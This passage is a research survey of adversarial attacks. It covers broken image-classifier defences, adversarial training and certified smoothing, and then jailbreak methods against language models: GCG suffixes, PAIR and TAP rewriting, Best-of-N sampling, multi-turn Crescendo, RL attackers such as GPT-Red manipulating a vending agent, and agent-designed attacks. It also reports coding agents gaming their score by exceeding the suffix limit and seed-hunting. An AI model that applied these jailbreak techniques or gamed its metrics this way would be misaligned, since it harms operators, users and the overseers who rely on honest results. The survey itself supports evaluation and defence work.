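| Defence | Reported accuracy | What the new attack changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50.0% | Averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nudges of the image | 0.16% |
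| Many yes-or-no classifiers combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | Removed a numerically unstable last step | under 5% |
| Ensemble of networks trained to differ | 48.4% | Used larger steps, more steps and a second kind of attack | 0% |
| Averaging over mixtures of the image with other images | about 57% | Averaged the gradient through the mixing at each step | 43.9% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | Aimed at each wrong class in turn | 37% |

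Running the attack for longer was nearly enough to defeat the ensemble. Its designers had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using fifty steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, where it levelled off. Repeating the attack three times from different starting points reduced accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already gets wrong and works back towards the original, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to zero.

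A detector called *The Odds are Odd* needed more thought. It assumed that an adversarial example's scores would shift under random noise more than a natural image's do, and its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Known attacks do leave traces of this sort. PGD keeps pushing until the network is abnormally sure of the wrong answer, while minimum-change attacks stop right beside the boundary, where a little noise flips the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural image xₜ from another class and minimised

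‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the list of raw class scores. The altered image then gets much the same scores as an ordinary picture of, say, a dog, and a test based on those scores has little to notice. This cut detection to 17%, and averaging over the noise cut it to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of the detectors in the last row of the table had done everything right, and at first expected the defence to survive. Each class had its own detector, and the highest score decided the label. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising all the scores together, including the correct one, which would leave the label unchanged. Even a perfect search for the maximum might not have produced a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found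 inconsistent losses in several of the thirteen papers.

The mixing defence kept 43.9%, but the network underneath it had 42.5% without any mixing, so the defence had added almost nothing.

### Signs of a bad test

Some results are signs that the attack used to test a defence may have been inadequate. The first five signs below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the sixth comes from Tramèr and colleagues.

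- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more. Images made on another network cut the pixel-encoding defence to 67%, when its designers' white-box attack had left 80%.
- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack, which probably means that the longer search got stuck.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large the changes. The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% at a budget of half the brightness range, which allows the attacker to turn every image into the same plain grey.
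- A much larger budget doesn't give the attack much more success.
- An attack tailored to the defence does hardly any better than one that ignores it.

The error-correcting defence's accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew, but its designers misread this clear sign and cited it as evidence that they were not obfuscating gradients. A defence can also pass all six checks and still be weak, as the per-class detectors nearly were.

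### The same error in 2026

AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, was meant to spare readers this work. But it uses a fixed definition of success, which does not fit a newer family of defences. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined classifiers that have a dummy class for every real one. A ten-class network gets twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". It is trained to label clean images of cats "cat" and attacked ones "dummy cat", but in use both answers count as "cat". The defence's inventors had presented it as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

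An ordinary attack pushes down the score for "cat". The easiest way to do so is to push the image into "dummy cat", where training has already prepared a place for it, and the final answer is still "cat". Yu and colleagues push down both scores at once, with most of the effort going to whichever is higher:

α × L(cat) + (1 − α) × L(dummy cat), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (z_cat − z_dummy)))

L is the loss for each label, the two z's are raw scores, and c sets how sharply the weight switches between them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading defence of this type had 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but 29.5% under the new attack, well below what plain adversarial training usually keeps. The new attack beat AutoAttack's result after three steps. Two related defences lost 10 and 26 percentage points.

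Research on privacy has repeated the mistake. In *model inversion*, an attacker who has a face-recognition network uses an image generator to reconstruct the faces of people in the network's training data. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) point out that papers on defences kept testing against one attack with its published settings, even when the defence changed the gradients that the attack relied on. Smith and colleagues replaced the attack's loss function with one whose gradient does not fade and raised the learning rate tenfold.

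With one defence, which suppresses gradients by design, an independent classifier recognised 10.5% of the reconstructed faces before the change and 69.2% after it. With another, the share rose from 40.1% to 87.3%. Networks with no defence also leaked more, so part of the increase reflects a better attack, but the largest increases were among the defences with the strongest privacy claims.

### Can AI agents find the attacks?

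Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They were thinking of fixed programs, but an AI agent can read a defence's paper, study its code and write an attack for it. AutoAdvExBench measures how often agents succeed.

To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after several hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers got 51 defences working, from 46 papers. They added 24 published defences that had been rewritten for a teaching course to make them easy to analyse. The agent has to produce altered images, and its score depends on how many of them the classifier still gets right, so nobody has to judge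 the quality of its work.

In March 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real research code. The agent that did best on the real code broke 21% of it and 54% of the teaching versions. The gap suggests that the agents failed more often because the code was untidy than because the ideas behind the defences were hard to defeat. Giving the agents the published paper describing the attack that had broken a defence made no significant difference. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what current agents can do.

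A high score on this benchmark would also change what testing designers can be expected to do. At present, a proper adaptive test takes an expert's time, and many defences never get one. Individual results warrant some caution because the researchers simplified certain defences to get them running, and breaking a simplified version doesn't prove that the original fails.

### What survived: adversarial training

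The two defences in the 2018 study that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not bring either below what its designers had claimed. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2014. The version that lasted is that of Mądry and colleagues, who wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with every entry between −ε and ε ]

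The inner part is the worst case from the definition of robustness, and the outer part is the search for weights θ that make this worst case as mild as possible. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to improve the network's performance on the altered images, so the attack adapts as the network learns. With seven steps of PGD, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

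The strength of adversarial training depends on how well its inner search, PGD, finds the worst-case change to each training image. If PGD comes close, the network trains on something near its real worst case. If another component of the defence hampers PGD, the training images are too easy, which is why so many attempts to improve adversarial training by adding to it have made it worse. For example, a defence that deleted random pixels and rebuilt the image kept 32% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training, though the same kind of network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone.

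Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of them correctly, while a similar network with ordinary training reached 95% in Athalye and colleagues' study. The protection is also specific to the attack used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel has only limited resistance to changes that are small by some other measure.

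Making a classifier more robust may also make its training data less private. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that three well-known defences against model inversion worked by steering networks towards *non-robust features*, patterns that help to classify an image but are invisible to people and easily destroyed by small changes. Networks that gave their training faces more protection were easier to fool. When the researchers reversed adversarial training, the share of faces that an attacker could reconstruct fell from 84% to 6.5%.

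Adversarially trained networks at first seemed to leak less than this account predicts. Smith and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to how leakage was measured. A standard classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions from one such network, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of them. All this evidence comes from face recognition, so it may not apply to other kinds of model.

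Scale has improved adversarial training more than new ideas have. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images, which put them at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 44% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson's team used a much larger network and a great many synthetic training images. They also fitted curves of robust accuracy against model size and amount of data, and the curves flatten out near 90%.

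That ceiling may be due as much to the test as to the networks. The same researchers showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer look like their original class. But closing the gap between 74% and 90% by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation, even though the test uses only thumbnail images in ten classes.

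Large commercial models are far from this level. This year Zhang and colleagues fooled several AI assistants with ordinary PGD run on public models, and they call visual robustness "still largely unsolved". Training an assistant to refuse harmful requests doesn't help against such attacks, because the assistant is answering honestly about the picture it perceives.

### What survived: randomized smoothing

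Adversarial training offers no guarantee against better attacks. *Certified* defences come with a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the classifier's answer. The most widely used is randomized smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its exact guarantee in 2019.

The method takes any classifier, adds random noise to the image many times, and returns the label that comes up most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If the top label comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no change with a straight-line (L2) length below

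R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

If σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the top label comes up 99% of the time, then in the worst case a single other label comes up the remaining 1% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If the top label came up only 90% of the time, the radius would be 0.64.

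The formula can be derived by treating the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on the image, and the boundary of the "cat" region as flat and at a distance r from the centre. The share of the cloud on the cat side, p_A, is then Φ(r/σ). If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards the boundary, the cloud moves with it and the share drops to Φ((r − d)/σ), so "cat" loses its majority only when d reaches r. Solving the first expression for r gives r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula above for the case where p_B is 1 − p_A. Real boundaries are not flat, but Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given share of "cat" answers, no other shape lets the attacker win with a smaller move than a flat boundary does.

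The proof uses only the classifier's answers, so obfuscated gradients cannot inflate the result. Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the defender estimates it from many samples and uses a cautious lower bound. If 1,000 noisy copies all come back as "cat", we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.993, and the largest radius we can certify with σ = 0.5 is 1.23. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

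### What a certificate does not cover

A radius of 1.16 is measured in L2 distance, so the change it allows per value is small when the attacker alters every pixel. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of about 5/255 per value, which is less than the usual test budget of 8/255. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it allows less than 1/255. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object can easily exceed the radius.

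The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier takes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that the answer stays "dog". There is a small chance that the sampling gave the defender a misleading estimate of p_A. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) cites earlier work in which rounding errors allowed attackers to break certificates that were valid in theory.

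Certification also lowers accuracy. In Jung and Szyller's experiments, a small CIFAR-10 network with smoothing at σ = 0.25 classified 74.4% of clean images correctly, with an average certified radius of 0.455. Another method, which tracks the range of possible values through each layer, can directly certify the standard budget of 8/255, but the network using it classified 35.9% of clean images correctly.

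### An audit with planted examples

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it is a poor guide to the images that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller proposed planting weak points and measuring how weak they are. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors put marked records, or *canaries*, into the training data and check whether the model leaks them.

A canary here is a training image with a wrong label. The auditors pick the images with the lowest value of

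m(x) − ε × ‖∇m(x)‖₁

where m is the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and ‖∇m(x)‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the entries in its gradient. This is the linear estimate of how much margin would be left after the worst change within the budget. They relabel these images as the rival class, train the network as usual, and keep the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label. Then they run PGD to see whether a small change brings back the correct one.

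They did this with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. An ordinary attack with a budget of 8/255 changed the label of 36.8% of the normal test images that the network had classified correctly. On the canaries, the attack restored the original label in 91.1% of cases, and in 61.1% it needed no more than half the budget. Two variants of adversarial training had similar robust accuracy, between 50% and 53%, but the attack restored the original label on 64.3% of the canaries for one and 88.6% for the other.

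The gap between 37% and 91% is less alarming than it looks. To learn that a particular ship is a truck, the network has to make an exception even though everything else it has learned points to "ship", so it isn't surprising that a small change to the image undoes the exception. The attack on a canary also moves the network towards the correct answer, whereas real attackers want a wrong one. The 91% therefore does not estimate how often anyone could fool the network on natural images. The comparison between defences is more useful because it separates methods with nearly equal robust accuracy, although nobody has yet shown that the ranking predicts failures in use.

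Certified defences held up better. Canaries had much smaller certified radii than normal images, as they should (0.061 against 0.449 for randomized smoothing), and some had none. But PGD never restored a label inside a certified radius, so the guarantee held.

### Go programs

Testers of image classifiers can specify what the attacker may do, which is not possible for most systems. In Go, the opponent may play any legal move, and there is no ε to limit the attack. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, in more than 97% of games. The adversary was a poor player by normal standards. It won mostly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then capturing the ring, because KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Amateurs could learn this strategy and beat KataGo with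 it.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of fixing this. They trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness. They also tried adversarial training in rounds, in which a new adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. Finally, they replaced the type of neural network. Some of the repaired programs stopped the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

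Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The program had not learned the general rule despite training on many examples, even though this was a single known weakness in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. With images, PGD can approximate the worst case fairly well at every step of adversarial training. In Go, finding the worst case means training a whole new opponent, so the program trains against only a few opponents and learns to beat those.

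## How are language models attacked in tests?

Search programs have had more trouble finding attacks in text than in images, even though a chatbot user can type anything. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that programs that need little computation break image classifiers far better than any person could, while expert humans routinely beat programs at jailbreaking.

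### Why text is harder to search than pixels

Projected gradient descent works on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The tester can't adjust a token slightly and has to replace it with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. Small changes in wording can also have large and unpredictable effects, so prompts very similar to one that nearly worked may not work at all.

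Whether an attack succeeded also depends on what the reply means. A chatbot may agree to a request and then write nothing useful, or answer a milder question than the one asked. A program that searches for attacks needs a proxy for success that it can compute after every attempt, such as the probability that the reply starts by agreeing, or a score from a judge model.

Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that nearly all the automated methods share. The program proposes candidate prompts, scores them against the target, selects the best, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. This may be a single string, a population of prompts, a conversation or the weights of an attacker model.

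### Gradient-guided token search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known white-box method, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG). It leaves the request alone and adds a suffix, usually of 20 tokens, which it adjusts to lower

loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

Here "opening" means the first few words of a reply that agrees to the request. For a homework tutor that must not give final answers, the opening might be a sentence promising the answer. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, p is about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. At 0.9 per token, p is about 0.35 and the loss is 1.1.

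Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the model's reply because a request has many possible answers and a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Targeting only the first word works less well, because the suffix added to the request may change the subject to something the model will discuss.

Each step of the search goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
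2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position. With 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each to measure the real loss.
4. Make the swap that gives the lowest loss.

A standard run takes 500 steps and 256,000 evaluations for one suffix. Most of that work goes into checking the gradient's estimates, which are reliable only for small changes. Replacing a token is a large change, so a swap estimated to lower the loss sharply may raise it.

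An older method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG only in choosing one position before each step and testing swaps there. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce an exact harmful string in 3% of cases, compared with 57% for GCG.

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues summed the gradients and losses over many requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A suffix built on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones against the same Llama model. Suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. When they tried several suffixes in turn, at least one worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. Running the search for longer eventually made the suffixes transfer less well, because they began to fit quirks of the models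 they were built on.

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text can easily catch them. Two years after GCG appeared, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommended methods that work directly on text.

### Random and genetic search

Some services report how probable each output token was, and an attacker can use these probabilities in place of a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, wrote a prompt template by hand for each model and added a suffix of 25 tokens. Their program changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. It tried up to 10,000 changes, with up to ten restarts. The method is essentially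 Square Attack, an earlier attack on image classifiers, applied to text.

The success of the random search depended heavily on where it started. Against Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone never worked, and adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. Starting the search for each hard request from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one raised it to 100%. The Claude models of the time did not reveal probabilities, but callers could write the first words of the model's reply, which made the search unnecessary. Such interface details have little to do with the model itself and belong in the threat model.

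Genetic search works with a population of prompts. *AutoDAN* (2023) starts with versions of an existing jailbreak that a language model has reworded. In each round, the program scores every prompt, keeps the best few unchanged, and makes new ones by swapping pieces between pairs of prompts. A language model occasionally rewords a prompt to add variety. HarmBench's default settings, as listed in *CRaFT* (2026), are 16 prompts and 100 rounds, or about 1,600 scored prompts. The results read like ordinary prose, so they are less likely than GCG's suffixes to set off a filter for gibberish. The original program stops when the reply contains none of the words on a list of typical refusals. This crude test can count a useless reply as a success.

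*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) showed that evolutionary search can work even when the attacker learns only whether a safety classifier flagged each query. One such search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330.

### Models that rewrite prompts

People find jailbreaks by reading the refusal, guessing what caused it, and rephrasing the request, rather than by swapping random tokens. In 2023 researchers began using language models to find jailbreaks the same way.

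*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and verdict, notes whether the latest attempt was an improvement, and writes a new prompt. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without access to the earlier ones.

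Chao and colleagues found it better to start many short attempts than to refine a few for a long time. They ran 30 attempts of at most three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, an open model, with about ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with 256,000. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests against Llama-2 and on none against Claude 2.

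*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. The attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator model removes those unlikely to work before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

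Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of their attack to measure what each contributed. Without branching (trying several variations per round instead of one), the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

### Repeated sampling

An attacker can also try repeatedly without using any feedback. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that makes random superficial changes to a request and sends new versions until one works. The original experiments allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request, according to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025).

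If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and almost 100% after 10,000. A model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 is therefore not safe from an attacker who uses a script to automate the attempts.

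The chance that a single attempt succeeds varies a lot from request to request, which makes it risky to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. Suppose the chance is 1% for half the requests and 0.001% for the other half. After 1,000 attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, so the overall success rate is about 50%. Ten times as many attempts raise it only to about 55%. Earlier work had found that success rates follow a power law in the number of attempts, which testers could use to predict the results of longer attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this and finds no clean power law.

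The successful variations are also unreliable. *Best-of-N* applied 480 of them to spoken requests and found that none worked on more than five requests, and that the same prompt often failed when sent again. Much of the method's success comes from randomness in how models choose their words, so blocking the particular prompts that worked does little to protect a model.

The methods so far differ mainly in how much the attacker can see:

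| Method | What the attacker must see | Usual budget for one request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 256,000 scored suffixes |
| Random search | Output probabilities | Up to 10,000 changes, and up to ten restarts |
| PAIR | Replies only | At most 90 queries |
| TAP | Replies only | Often under 30 queries |
| Best-of-N | Replies only | Up to 10,000 queries |

The query budgets are not strictly comparable, because GCG scores a suffix without generating a reply, whereas each query in PAIR or TAP also requires running an attacker model and a judge. Even so, PAIR and TAP need strikingly few queries and little information about the target model. Their attacker model has already learned a great deal about how people persuade and rephrase, and GCG does not use this knowledge.

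The success rates above are for models that have long since been replaced. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) reports that simple single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail, but attackers who adapt to a model's refusals remain a credible threat. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) also finds many static attacks ineffective against frontier models. Attacks that refine their prompts do better but use far more tokens.

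### Conversations over several turns

PAIR sends each prompt to its target model separately. In a real conversation, an attacker can build on the model's earlier replies, as the Crescendo attack does. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) describes how Crescendo starts with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for a little more each time, referring to the model's replies. Safeguards that mainly check the user's prompts can miss the attack because no single message has to look harmful.

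The automated version uses an attacker model and a judge. In the set-up that *PsychoPass* (2026) describes, the judge rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the forbidden goal. The attack succeeds if a reply scores at least 0.8 within eight turns, and otherwise fails. The attacker may backtrack up to twice to get around a refusal without restarting the conversation.

Later methods add more planning to the same idea. *THRD* (2026) lists one that explores many conversations at once as a tree and another that divides the planning, attacking and checking among several agents.

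Much of this machinery may now be unnecessary. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models a single set of instructions and a harmful goal, then left them to talk to nine target models for ten turns. The researchers report a 97% success rate, but they count a harmful request as successful if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm grade.

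Results varied widely between target models. DeepSeek-V3 gave a reply of the worst grade on 90% of the 70 requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet on under 3%. The attackers differed nearly as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because it repeatedly revealed its plans to the target. When a model without reasoning training played the attacker on a subset of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies received the worst grade. This suggests that planning matters, although only one such model was tested.

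### Training the attacker

An attacker model that only reads its past attempts loses that information when the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning retains what worked by changing the model's weights so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker this way in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, using a classifier's score as the reward.

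Automated attackers tend to find one trick and repeat it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier methods produced attacks that were varied or effective, but rarely both. They therefore generated a varied list of goals first and treated the attacks as a separate problem. In *Auto-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the attacker explore whole strategies rather than fill in fixed templates.

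The attacking model can also be trained during the attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker's weights after each group of attempts on a request. It rewards the best attempt in a group rather than the average, because an attacker needs only one success. With 120 attempts per request, the method succeeded on an average of 72.4% of requests, compared with 55.9% for a Best-of-N baseline.

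OpenAI has taken the approach furthest. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. They started from GPT-5.5 and trained it mostly on prompt injection, with some jailbreaks. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defending model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a harmful goal.
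2. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it out on the defender as it goes, revising the draft after each reply.
3. A set of checks rejects any final attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its job.
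5. Both models learn from the result.

The rules matter because a model in training will use any shortcut that increases its reward. In the jailbreak tasks, for instance, the attacker could have pasted harmful text into its own message and asked for a translation. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks because the reply gives the user no new information.

An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while one trained against many learned to probe each for its particular weakness. Attacks that beat one defender often failed against others. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising an attack after each reply worked better than sending the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

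In a final trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item for resale at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### How human red-teaming is organised

GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios than human red-teamers had, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of situations or kinds of attack that the model misses. Human testing is also slow and expensive, so organisers have to decide how long each person gets and who checks the results.

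In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues describe how the data company Scale AI tested four defences of a small Llama model. A tester had 30 minutes to get a harmful reply through an ordinary chat window. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked any claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester could try, and another reviewer checked the result. Finally, a GPT-4o classifier screened everything the reviewers approved.

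Testers produced 537 successful attack conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each. Successful attacks on the main set of requests took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Testers labelled each conversation with its main tactic and explained their choices, so developers can study how the attacks worked as well as count them.

The choice of testers limits what such an exercise can find. Most of Scale's testers had already tested at least three frontier models, but all were native English speakers from the United States or Canada, and few had scientific training. They struggled with the biology questions, so the company dropped the 30-minute limit for that part and let them choose which questions to work on. They spent 240 hours on it in total. If these testers fail, that is weak evidence that a biologist would fail too.

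Public competitions involve many more people, but the organisers have much less control over who takes part. Nasr and colleagues ran one with over 500 participants. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes a larger data set, with 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system protected by its safety classifiers, and participants had to get the system to answer eight set questions. According to Davies and colleagues, participants spent about 3,700 hours on this and held more than 300,000 chats. Prizes attract skilled people, but they also lead everyone to focus on the goal that earns the prize.

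After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI staff first determine whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, according to *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. They then turn the good examples into automated tests that they can repeat on later models. Because these tests are static, they can show that an old vulnerability has returned but not that a new attacker would fail.

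### AI agents that design attacks

In all the automated methods above, people wrote the search procedure. During 2026 AI agents began to write it themselves.

*Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attacks in the GCG family, their results, and a program for scoring new ones. An agent read the existing code, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and studied the result, then repeated this for about 100 rounds. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for danger. The best algorithm written by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 got 32 of 40 new harmful requests past it, compared with 19 for the best published algorithm.

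In a second experiment, the agents developed attack algorithms by trying to make small models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then tested these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model hardened against prompt injection. The best algorithm succeeded every time, while the strongest published method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning of its settings. Since the agents had never worked on that model or that task, they had found better general search methods, not just a weakness in one target.

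Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again. When the researchers took away the library and supplied only GCG, the agents did far worse. The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions, for example, one began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its score in development but not on new targets. Anyone who uses agents this way needs a separate test that the agents can't see.

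All of this required white-box access. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), from Microsoft, used a coding agent to attack models it could reach only through their public interfaces. The agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreak prompts, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the new version if its score improves. Success makes up 60% of the score. The rest rewards variety, novelty and coverage of different harms and models, to keep the agent from settling on one trick.

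Gautam and colleagues compared agents with three levels of freedom in 30 rounds of attacks on GPT-4.1. In the later rounds, an agent that could only change numbers, such as how often to use each technique, averaged a success rate of 46%. One that could also add new prompt templates averaged 64%, and one that could rewrite the whole program averaged 79%. But the last two agents reached 83% and 85% in their best rounds, so rewriting the program mainly made success more consistent.

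Producing two sets of 200 prompts in this way took about 15 hours and cost $116. Adaptive attacks used to be expensive enough to deter many people, but *For Research Purpose Only* argues from costs like these that developers can no longer count on that. The paper's own agent-based attack succeeded on 72% to 86% of attempts against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

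## What does an attack success rate tell us?

An attack success rate depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. The tester decides which requests to send, how many attempts to allow, who judges the replies, how much harmful help counts as a success, and what the attacker may spend.

Attack success rates reported under the name HarmBench can come from different tests. The HarmBench set contains 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests and grades the replies with a classifier built on Llama-2-13B. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same requests without any attack and uses a different classifier. Its HarmBench score therefore measures how a model responds to direct requests, and a model can score very well even if any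 jailbreak would work on it.

The wording of the requests matters too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get a gun in order to shoot a crowd. That person could leave out the crowd and ask an ordinary question, so refusing the full version protects very little.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. The formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, then gives

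10 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

100 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

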